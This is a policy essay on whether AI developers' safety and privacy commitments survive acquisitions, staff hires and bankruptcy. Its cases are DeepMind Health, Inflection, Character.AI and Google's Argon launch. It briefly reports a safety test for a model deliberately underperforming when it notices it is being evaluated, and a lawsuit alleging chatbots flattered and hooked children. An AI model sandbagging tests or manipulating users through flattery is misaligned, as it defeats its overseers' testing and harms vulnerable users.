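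Thirteen days is not long, but Google had reasons to hurry. Its previous flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines by August, and its best available model had fallen behind those of several rivals. DeepMind engineers blamed the missed deadlines on the company's neglect of coding, so those delays are not evidence of caution. But Google had a competitive model ready in Argon and still held it back for a stated safety reason.

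It is harder to credit Google's size or wealth, because an independent laboratory in its position might have done the same. Anthropic, which no larger company had bought, had already restricted its strongest model to a few trusted organisations. The US government had set up a voluntary process for vetting such models before release, and Pichai had signed the White House accord the day before the announcement.

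The documents released with the model are much fuller than those of 2025. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model under the company's frontier safety framework, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report includes independent testing and considers whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the report's 217 pages but found many of the scores impossible to interpret. He also found that Google changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

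Despite its flattering comparisons, the Argon report is good evidence of safety work, and it supports the claim that a large owner can run a serious testing programme. But Google wrote its safety framework years after it bought DeepMind, so the report does little to show that an owner will keep promises it inherited from the company it bought, such as the founders' original terms.

### When the trusted executive steps back

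The main objection to relying on trust is that it is placed in one person, and nobody inherits that person's influence if they leave, or if they stay and lose an argument. DeepMind began to test this objection on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up daily control of the laboratory.

Hassabis's influence had always been informal. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) list Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn as resigning from the company's board on 24 January 2014, the month of the sale. Three new directors joined the same day, and one of them, Kenneth Yi, was still on the two-person board when it approved the 2024 accounts. After the sale, Hassabis's leverage came largely from the damage he could do by leaving. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news of his move, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), although the departure of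 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, became public at the same time.

*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains the messages Pichai and Hassabis sent to Google staff, describes Hassabis's new role as advisory. He would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, work with Pichai on AGI strategy, and "help influence what is to come". Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, and told everyone to keep moving fast. Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right for humanity, but neither man mentioned safety by name or said who would settle disputes about it.

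Employees disagree with the company about what the change means. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called the reshuffle a small step in a gradual trend, and another said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research, and Hassabis would stay in London. Neither account is strong evidence, because the engineers were anonymous and plainly unhappy, and the spokesperson had good reason to reassure people.

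The Argon restriction is better evidence, and it favours Google. Kavukcuoglu announced it eight weeks after he took over, so the laboratory took at least one costly precaution after Hassabis stopped running it. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years, and the laboratory may have adopted Hassabis's habits. However, this was only one launch, and the government was watching.

Dean's departure raises a different doubt. After 27 years at Google, he left to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, which is a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. This runs against the argument about fundraising. A laboratory inside Alphabet doesn't have to court investors, but Alphabet has its own shareholders, and Dean thought he would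 have more freedom without them. He still has ties to Alphabet, which is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

Those who favor relying on trust can reply that formal boards have a poor record too. DeepMind's safety board met once. OpenAI's board had much stronger powers, including the legal authority that DeepMind's founders never got. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

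This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a board is enough, but a weaker defence of relying on trust alone. The OpenAI directors failed because they lacked support among the people who did the work, and an executive can lack it too. Neither a board nor trust does much for employees lower down. Turner spent months arguing inside Google against the Pentagon contract and tried to enlist Dean as an ally before he resigned over it. He had no part in the decision, and those who did either disagreed with him or lost the argument.

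Some of his former colleagues in London no longer rely on this kind of influence. In May 2026 they began campaigning for a union, the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory, partly to regain leverage over how Google uses their work. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

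## The case that only promises an outsider can enforce survive

A recognised union would give DeepMind's staff some standing that did not depend on their managers' goodwill. People who hold the third view of acquisitions think every promise needs similar independent backing, because a new owner can rewrite a pledge alone but needs the other party's agreement to change a contract.

For two years, DeepMind publicly promised to keep patients' data away from Google, then in November 2018 it handed its health business to Google. That month, Julia Powles, a legal researcher then at New York University, told the Financial Times, in an article that BIIA reprinted, that she had always considered the promise "meaningless without a contractual back-up" and that the handover was proof.

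DeepMind Health is a good test because DeepMind made several promises about the same data at about the same time, and only some were backed by contracts. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so the health team's move within the corporate group was not quite a sale, but it did give control of the work to managers who had not made the promises.

### The Royal Free agreement

In July 2015, clinicians at the Royal Free London, one of the NHS trusts that run Britain's public hospitals, approached DeepMind about building software with the trust's patient data. The result was Streams, a phone app that alerted specialists when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that has few early symptoms. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to the test results and did not use AI.

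*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) reconstructs the deal from its paperwork. (Hodson is the journalist who later reported on DeepMind's ethics agreement with Google.) The trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google UK, not DeepMind, in September 2015. The agreement allowed tools for diagnosis and decision support across many illnesses, well beyond kidney injury. It did not restrict the use of AI or require anyone to keep the records apart from Google's other data. According to TechCrunch, DeepMind also applied that year for ethical approval to use AI on the records, but it has always maintained that it never used AI on them.

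The records identified patients by name and covered every admission and discharge over more than five years, along with blood tests. Nobody asked the patients or told them. British rules let hospitals share records without explicit consent for a patient's direct care, and DeepMind and the trust relied on this exception. The trust estimated that kidney injury affects about one in six inpatients, so Powles and Hodson doubted that DeepMind was providing direct care to the rest.

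DeepMind and the trust replied jointly that the paper misrepresented how the NHS uses technology and contained significant errors (Digital Health, *Google's DeepMind will deploy Streams at Taunton and Somerset*). DeepMind also complained formally to the journal, whose editor described the dispute in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018).

In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, announced that the trust had broken the law when it provided the records of about 1.6 million patients, partly because it had not adequately informed them (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy, and commission an outside audit.

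The regulator ruled against the hospital trust, not DeepMind. Data protection law at the time placed most duties on the "controller", which decides how and why to use personal data, and far fewer on a "processor", which handles data on the controller's instructions. The regulator treated DeepMind as a processor, which left the trust responsible for a project that depended on DeepMind's expertise. Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, because it had so much discretion over what it did with the records.

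Royal Free London defended the tests as a normal safety precaution. It maintained that it had controlled the data throughout and that nobody had shared the data with Google's services. DeepMind was more apologetic and conceded that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought too much about what doctors wanted and too little about its accountability to patients.

### The pledge and the review panel

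Mustafa Suleyman, who led the health work, promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", as quoted in ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. Powles and Hodson found "little to no legal foundation" for such assurances in the original agreement, though they saw no reason to doubt that DeepMind meant them. They published this twenty months before the move to Google.

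But DeepMind and the trust replaced the original agreement in November 2016, when they began the five-year partnership that Royal Free London (2016) announced. Reviewers who later read DeepMind's hospital contracts found clear limits on how it could use the data. So by 2018 the hospitals had a contractual right to insist that DeepMind use their records only for care, but the promise of separation from Google still rested mainly on public statements.

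DeepMind had also set up an Independent Review Panel to scrutinise its health work. The panel had nine unpaid members, a budget of £50,000 a year, and freedom to hire any expert without DeepMind's approval (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Members did not sign non-disclosure agreements and could talk to the press whenever they liked. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. The panel was much more open than the secretive safety board Google had agreed to in 2014.

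However, the panel could not block a contract or a new use of data, or stop DeepMind from abolishing it. DeepMind paid the panel's costs and, under rules agreed in 2018, had the final say on new members.

The reviewers don't seem to have been looking for reasons to criticize DeepMind. They praised its work with patients and rejected the suspicion that it had a hidden profit motive. Suleyman said he had chosen people who could be "angry and critical", and they might have wanted to find fault because seeming too friendly to the company that funded them would hurt their reputations. But DeepMind controlled the money and appointments, which if anything gave them a reason to be gentle.

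In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive wanted to change what the current one had agreed to. The law would still apply, but the panel worried about promises that went further than the law required. It urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet so that its commitments would have "enduring force".

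The reviewers also struggled to work out what the Google pledge meant. DeepMind's website promised that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet a research project on breast scans was going to use Google's cloud service. The reviewers accepted that this might be perfectly secure, but asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what the pledge ruled out. A court would have had trouble enforcing a promise that well-informed reviewers could not interpret.

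### The move to Google

DeepMind announced on 13 November 2018 that it was transferring its health unit to Google and disbanding the panel, according to Research Professional News. The Streams team would join Google Health, a new unit run from California, while researchers would stay at DeepMind. Hassabis said that one reason for joining Google had been to bring DeepMind's technology to the world faster. A spokesperson said the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one, though the same reasoning would have equally supported creating a global panel.

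Phil Booth of medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group, objected that DeepMind's staff had promised not to give Google the data, so DeepMind's owners had given Google the staff, "data included". Powles called the change "trust demolition", as Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported. She also said it was "sleight of hand" to suggest that Google could process the data without associating them with its accounts, products or services.

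Whether Google broke the pledge depends on how one reads it. People worried about advertising probably took it to mean that Google would not add medical records to what it already knew about them, and no critic produced evidence that it had. But Streams was now a Google product, and the Royal Free later agreed to move it to Google's cloud. Google therefore seems to have broken the pledge if "products or services" is given its plain meaning.

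Google and DeepMind could cite the hospitals' continuing control of the data. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind had promised to keep the data "strictly separate" from Google projects. Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018) quoted the trust's assurance that "nothing will change without our consent". Julian Huppert, the panel's former chair, had just spent two years examining DeepMind's promises. He was confident that Google would handle the data properly because the hospitals still controlled it.

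Google needed each trust's agreement to take over its contract, and getting the answers took ten months. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reports that the Royal Free and Imperial College Healthcare, which were using Streams, moved their contracts to Google. So did Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals, which were working with DeepMind on research. Imperial first carried out a full assessment of the effects on data protection, according to the trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*.

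Taunton and Somerset agreed too, even though it had stopped using Streams after a pilot in 2018. Its contract had two years left and it wanted to keep working with Google.

Yeovil District Hospital refused. It had signed a five-year contract in 2017, HSJ reported, but concluded after working with DeepMind's team that it did not need the app. It did not mention privacy, and it remained a partner of Google Health in a looser sense. Its refusal is good evidence that a hospital could say no, but not that hospitals used this power to defend the pledge.

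### Who had a right to object

The promises fared differently after the move, and the differences broadly follow who could do something about a breach.

| Promise | Who could act on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Use patient data only for care, on the hospital's instructions | The hospital under its contract, and the regulator under data law | Google accepted limits of this kind in its own contracts |
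| Change nothing in a contract without the hospital's consent | The hospital, by refusing | Five trusts moved to Google and one left |
| Correct the failings found in 2017 | The regulator | The Royal Free finished the work by July 2019 |
| Never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services | Nobody with a clear right | Google took over the app and the contracts |
| Let an independent panel review the work | Nobody | DeepMind closed the panel |

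The regulator's demands continued through the reorganisation. The law firm Linklaters audited the trust's use of Streams in 2018 and found it lawful but recommended improvements. DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* reports that one was a minor change to the company's agreement. When the move to Google became public, the ICO said it expected the measures set out in its audits to stay in place. According to Royal Free London, the ICO confirmed in July 2019 that the trust had done everything required and said it had no outstanding concerns.

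This is a better comparison than most in the field because the owner, the app and the patients were the same for every promise, so differences in owners' trustworthiness can't explain the results. However, some promises were easier to keep than others. Google could accept limits on data use with little difficulty, since it had announced no plan to use the data for anything else, but keeping Streams separate would have meant giving up the reorganisation. How easy each promise was to keep could therefore explain most of the table without any effect from contracts.

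The ten months of negotiation are harder to explain that way. If the hospitals' consent had been a formality, Google would have had no reason to wait for it, and Yeovil could not have left. The contracts changed how Google behaved, though they protected the hospitals and not the patients or the public.

The hospitals' interests differed from their patients'. Before the public knew about the records, the Royal Free had signed a non-binding memorandum with DeepMind that listed "reputational gain" among the reasons for the partnership. The trust had also broken data protection law. A trust in that position may not vigorously enforce a pledge made to its patients, and an outsider's right to enforce a pledge protects the public only if the outsider is willing to use it.

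Patients wanted to enforce the promises but could not. Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people for misusing their private information between 2015 and 2017. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim on 11 December 2024 (*Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another*, 2024).

UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains why the patients' claim against Google failed. In this kind of action, one person represents everybody, so everybody must have the same interest in the claim. The court therefore had to consider the patient with the weakest possible case, perhaps someone who had visited once for nothing sensitive, suffered no distress, and talked about the visit on social media. That patient's case would probably not be serious enough in law, so the claim failed for everybody. Patients with stronger cases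 could in theory bring their own claims, but few people would sue Google alone over a blood test.

Prismall's case was about the original transfer of records, not the later pledge, so no court has decided whether patients could have enforced the pledge. But the case exposes a weakness in Powles's version of the third view, because a legal right is of little use if enforcing it costs more than any one person stands to gain. The hospitals had contracts, lawyers and an app that Google wanted them to keep using, which gave them leverage that 1.6 million patients lacked.

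### What Streams saved, and how it ended

DeepMind publicised the benefits of Streams before anyone had evaluated it, reporting in February 2017 that some nurses estimated it saved them up to two hours a day (DeepMind, 2017). *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) later provided evidence on its financial effects.

The researchers compared the Royal Free Hospital, which introduced Streams alongside a specialist response team and a treatment protocol, with Barnet General Hospital, which did not. The same trust runs both. For the main cost analysis, they compared patients who developed kidney injury in hospital between May and September 2016, before the change, with similar patients in the same months of 2017. The average adjusted cost of an admission fell by £2,323 at the Royal Free, from £12,177 to £9,853, and by £201 at Barnet.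 Subtracting Barnet's fall, to remove savings that would probably have happened anyway, leaves a saving of £2,123 per admission.

That saving is large, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from £222 to £4,024, and using a longer period before the change reduces it to £1,631. It also leaves out the cost of the technology. Connell and colleagues calculated that the system would save money overall only if it cost less than about £1,600 per admission. DeepMind had been supplying Streams free and planned to charge later, so nobody could say how much the NHS would eventually save.

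It is also unclear where the saving came from. Patients were no more likely to recover their kidney function by the time they left hospital, which was the study's main outcome. Connell and colleagues suggested that the most likely sources were shorter stays and less time in surgery, but neither change was statistically significant on its own, and a separate analysis in the same paper found that stays had become longer at both hospitals. The study also cannot separate the app's effect from that of the specialist team that answered its alerts. Several of its authors, including Suleyman, worked for DeepMind, although an independent committee reviewed the analysis.

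*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019), a companion study of emergency patients, found clearer benefits for the staff's work. The share of cases doctors failed to recognise fell from 12.4% to 3.3%, and doctors recognised the condition sooner. Again, patients' recovery did not suddenly improve. Both studies used data from before the move to Google Health, so the reorganisation did not cause any savings from Streams.

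Google had justified the move by saying it could spread Streams around the world, but it withdrew the app less than three years later. It told Imperial that it planned to decommission Streams, and Imperial stopped using the app at the end of July 2021. By August, nearly all the NHS trusts had reportedly given it up (Olsen, *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*). Google said it had made the decision before it broke up its health division that summer. The Royal Free kept using the app for the time being, but its five-year agreement from 2016 was almost over.

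The hospitals' contracts gave them control of their patients' records, and as far as anyone has shown, Google respected that control to the end. Imperial's doctors still lost an app that, according to the trust, had given them more time for patients.

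## Whether the form of the deal decides which promises carry over

Google had to ask each NHS trust for consent before taking over DeepMind's contracts, which allowed Yeovil to refuse. A licence-and-hire deal doesn't require this consent because the contracts stay with the old company.

Suppose a developer has promised that its safety team can stop a launch. A buyer then hires most of the staff and pays for a licence so they can keep using what they built without being sued. The developer is still bound by its promise but may no longer have a safety team or any new models to launch. The buyer now employs the people who did the checking but has promised the developer's users nothing, and neither company has clearly broken the original promise.

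Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Google's with Character.AI, both from 2024, show how far this happens in practice.

### What Inflection had promised

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in March 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed as a friendly companion. In July 2023 the company signed on to the White House commitments. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), Inflection AI described safety as the reason for its founding and promised a paper on the safety of its systems.

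Three months later, Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) went further. Inflection's safety team was independent of the product and technical teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. The company would not launch a model that failed its internal tests. The safety team watched for misuse around the clock, and the chief executive reviewed all training data with the company's lawyers. Inflection also planned to open its rewards for reporting faults to more of the public by the end of 2023 and to publish research on AI companions in 2024.

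On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later found that Microsoft had hired almost the whole team, including Suleyman and Simonyan. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence, paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring, and increased Inflection's line of credit.

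Microsoft told the regulator that buying the whole company was not an option because it would have produced no material synergies. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or brand, the part of the business to which Inflection's promises were attached.

### What became of Pi and the pledges

Inflection got a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned towards business customers. For occasional technical support during the transition, Microsoft agreed to lend back some of the staff it had hired. In August 2024 Inflection said it would limit how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce strain on its computer chips. It also said it would let them export their conversations.

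The deal may have contributed to the shortage of chips, because Microsoft had also acquired access to computing clusters. But Pi was already struggling. In February 2024 it ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by British web visits, and its share stayed flat over the following months while many rivals grew. Microsoft argued that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development. Inflection might well have had to cut Pi back even if Microsoft had hired nobody.

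The safety pledges are harder to trace. Inflection did not renounce them, and on 21 May 2024, two months after the deal, both it and Microsoft were listed among the companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments. By December 2025 Microsoft had published the required safety framework but Inflection had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The deal may explain Inflection's omission, but Mistral AI, which had stayed independent, had not published a framework either. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that ten of sixteen signatories had publicly fallen short of some part of the commitments, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

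Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the White House pledges, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Inflection met 11 indicators (36.7%) and Microsoft met 22 (73.3%). Inflection came last among the seven original signatories, 30 percentage points behind the next lowest. Its small size may explain much of its low score, because the scores depend on what companies disclose, and four of the eight companies that signed in September 2023 got the same score.

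Inflection earned one of its 11 points for empowering its trust and safety team, and only Google also got that credit. Wang and colleagues cited the role of safety checks before launch and the team's authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. This closely matches Inflection's policy of October 2023, which the company wrote before almost everyone left. By the end of 2024, the team that earned the point may have been working at Microsoft for nine months.

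The July 2023 pledges were also easy for a shrunken company to keep. The pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so Inflection could keep those pledges without doing anything if it built no such model.

Microsoft and Inflection had made the same White House pledges on the same day, so Inflection's former staff joined a company that had also made them. Inflection had separately promised that an independent safety team could block a launch, and none of the terms the CMA published required Microsoft to preserve that power.

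### Why hiring counted as a merger

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is a set of business activities, which may or may not be a company, so a buyer can acquire one without buying shares.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", because each employee had chosen to resign and accept a separate offer, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still owned Pi and all its intellectual property. The CMA looked at whether Microsoft had got more than it could have by hiring people and buying licences separately on the open market. It concluded that Microsoft had, because the team arrived with shared know-how, established projects and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The regulator considered that the team and its know-how would have been enough to support this conclusion because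 technology in the field dates so quickly, and that the licence strengthened the case.

The law also required the two businesses together to supply at least a quarter of some service in Britain. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT with Microsoft's products because of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Their combined share, including Pi, was 60–70% of visits to the chatbots the CMA compared, although Pi contributed less than five percentage points.

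The CMA then cleared the deal without a deeper investigation because Pi was a weak competitor. Rivals did not see Pi's main selling point, its emotional intelligence, as a serious threat, and they could copy its features if customers came to value them. Potential business customers saw no reason to prefer Inflection's models to those of established suppliers. Losing Inflection as a competitor would therefore make little difference.

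The CMA did not treat every AI partnership as a merger. As the law firm Weil explains, the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under British merger law is "material influence", and the CMA accepted that Microsoft had none over Mistral. On the CMA's reasoning, Inflection's case differed because the team moved.

For competition purposes, then, an important part of Inflection moved to Microsoft with its staff. But the company that had made the safety promises did not move, and the CMA had no reason to consider those promises because it was examining only competition.

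### Character.AI before and after Google

Google hired fewer people in its deal with Character.AI. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with "certain members" of the research team, according to Potter Anderson (2024), which advised Google. Most of the other employees stayed at Character.AI, which also kept its legal problems.

The most serious of these began before the deal. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of the service's chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024, six months before the founders left. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, Google and Alphabet later that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Garcia (2025) argued in testimony to the US Senate that the company had designed its chatbots to hook children, with human mannerisms, constant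 flattery and a detailed memory of each user. She has a stake in the case, but if she is right, the founders' departure did not create the problem.

Character.AI made more safety promises after the founders left. According to Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*, after the first lawsuits it promised parental controls, stronger content filters, notices about time spent on the app and eventually a separate model for minors. In October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan (2025) linked the decision to those lawsuits in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

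Character.AI's record on child safety is disputed. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company and both founders, objected that the ban covered only one feature. Under-18s could still use Stories, which, according to the complaint, depicts explicit and romantic scenarios. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) reports that investigators for New York's attorney general recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of tests on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. Character.AI disputed the attorney general's account of its safety practices and pointed to its age checks and filters.

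The deal probably weakened the business. By 2025 Character.AI had stopped developing its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. PYMNTS also counted at least six similar deals since early 2024 and found that they often left start-ups struggling to survive. Yet Character.AI was still a working business, with 20 million monthly users that year and annualised revenue that it expected to rise from about $30 million to $50 million by December.

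When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it blamed legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI talent. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that by late summer the company's managers feared it could not survive the loss of staff. The legal expenses came at least partly from a product that existed before the Google deal. The trouble keeping staff may have more to do with that deal, though the lawsuits probably made it worse. A lawyer for the company said employees had lost faith in its trajectory.

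Disney then repeated the pattern. It had already hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer. In September it hired most of the remaining employees and let them work on keeping the service running during the sale. This time the hiring followed the collapse in confidence, so it cannot have been the original cause. It may have kept the service running long enough to find a buyer.

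### Selling private chats in bankruptcy

A bankrupt company has a strong reason to sell its users' data, because it owes money and the data may be among its most valuable assets. Congress began requiring a privacy ombudsman after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell its customer list despite having promised not to. The requirement applies only when a sale would break the company's own privacy policy.

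The bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, shows how much depends on the wording of the privacy policy. Since 2007 the company had warned customers in its policy that it might sell their data in a merger or sale of assets. It had also promised that the policy's requirements would apply to the buyer, as the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted in its 2025 ruling. The ombudsman recommended asking customers to opt in, and other safeguards. The court allowed the sale, and the buyer agreed to keep and strengthen the policy, according to a summary by Midpage.

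The court made two rulings that matter for other companies. It held that the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing is the one that counts, which makes it harder for customers to rely on reassurances given elsewhere. It also held that bankruptcy rules do not broadly displace state privacy law, but found that the state consent requirements did not bar this particular sale.

Character.AI's promise not to sell personal information is less clear. Its policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy*, has a clause that lets it disclose data in a sale of the business. Unlike 23andMe's, that clause does not require the buyer to follow the policy afterwards. Character.AI can argue that selling a business along with its data is different from selling the data. A user who read only the promise not to sell would probably not expect that distinction.

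De Boer (2026) reports in *42 States Move to Block Character.AI's Auction* that the court has ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. On 20 November, 42 attorneys general filed their objection to the proposed sale, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The sale also included the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged.

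*We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) describes the attorneys general's three main legal arguments. First, a company cannot use bankruptcy to escape state privacy rules, because federal law requires a company operating in bankruptcy to manage its property as state law demands. Second, another federal law generally forbids companies from disclosing the data of children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Third, they argued that the platform itself cannot be transferred without the safeguards required by state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots.

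The 23andMe ruling helps the states because it left state privacy law in force, but it also helps Character.AI because the court still approved the sale. Even if the judge approves the Character.AI deal, that may not protect the buyer. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that regulators may still act against a buyer if the data was originally collected or transferred unlawfully.

The December terms leave out under-18s' accounts, which gives the states part of what they wanted. Other users' information moves with the platform so that they can keep using their accounts. The states had also asked the court to remove other sensitive data, including chats about mental health, self-harm and eating disorders. The announced exclusion depends on age, not subject, so adults' chats on these topics would still pass to the buyer. If a child gave a false age and the company's age checks missed it, the company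 could also treat that child as an adult.

### What followed the staff

In both of the 2024 deals, the employees took their know-how and habits with them. Inflection's safety researchers may well test models at Microsoft much as they did before, but now under Microsoft's rules. The published pledges and privacy policies stayed with the old companies, along with the users. The safety team's power to stop a launch was the promise most completely lost, because it required both a team and someone willing to back that team.

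Legal claims carried over more readily than promises did. Google had only bought a licence and hired some staff, yet it joined Character.AI in settling several families' lawsuits, and the founders became defendants in Kentucky after they had left. The settlements do not establish that Google was liable, but they suggest that a licence-and-hire deal protects a buyer less reliably from lawsuits than from a developer's voluntary pledges, which nobody could sue Google or Microsoft to enforce.

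Buying the whole company avoids immediately separating its promises from its people, but the promises can still lapse, as the weapons ban did after Google bought all of DeepMind.

The form of a deal seems to matter mainly because it determines who has to approve the deal. Users had no say in either 2024 deal, and the CMA reviewed Microsoft's only after it was completed and only for its effect on competition. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale needs a judge's permission, which gave the states a chance to object before any data was transferred. Less than two weeks after the states objected, the company announced that children's accounts were no longer part of the sale.

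The timing suggests the objection worked, but the buyer may have had its own reasons for not taking those accounts. Under-18s could no longer use the app's main feature, and their chats could have led to years of litigation.

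## Whether the sale causes safety and research work to shrink

Developers that haven't been acquired also drop safety promises, so when a promise fails after a sale, the sale is only one possible cause. Blaming the sale means guessing what the developer would have done under its old owners.

If independent laboratories cut safety work about as fast as acquired ones, the buyer's control explains little of the cuts. A rich owner might even deserve credit for cutting it more slowly than a struggling start-up would have. Such a result would not surprise people who trust only enforceable promises.

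### Promises that failed without a buyer

In July 2023 OpenAI made one of the few safety promises that included a number. It set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to its share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

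Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the pledge would have lost much of its value as the company acquired more computing power, because it covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it.

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

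The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still exists and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. Nobody seems to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff would show no change. If anything was lost, it was a single group with an overall view of the risks, which is much harder to measure.

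Anthropic's main retreat was dropping its conditional pledge to pause development in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, also objects that Anthropic complied with the law by writing a second, weaker framework that has no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and clashing with the Pentagon. thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial but suspects that circumstances forced some of them.

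Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories of the White House commitments, and the average company met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, even though it had disbanded its superalignment team that year. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Most of these companies had not changed hands, so a missing safety practice at an acquired laboratory is weak evidence that the buyer is to blame.

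The scores are a limited baseline. They depend on what companies disclose, and a company may have good reasons not to reveal how it guards its models. Wang and colleagues also scored each company only once, so the results cannot show whether any company's performance fell after a deal. A second round under the same rules would be much more useful for that. The scores do not cover xAI because it never signed.

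### Moves back towards safety

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both moved people and computing power towards safety, again without anyone buying either company.

Anthropic postponed the start of training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

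A hundred people is a lot, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many work on making the models more capable. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The extra safety staff may only be helping safety work keep up with that progress.

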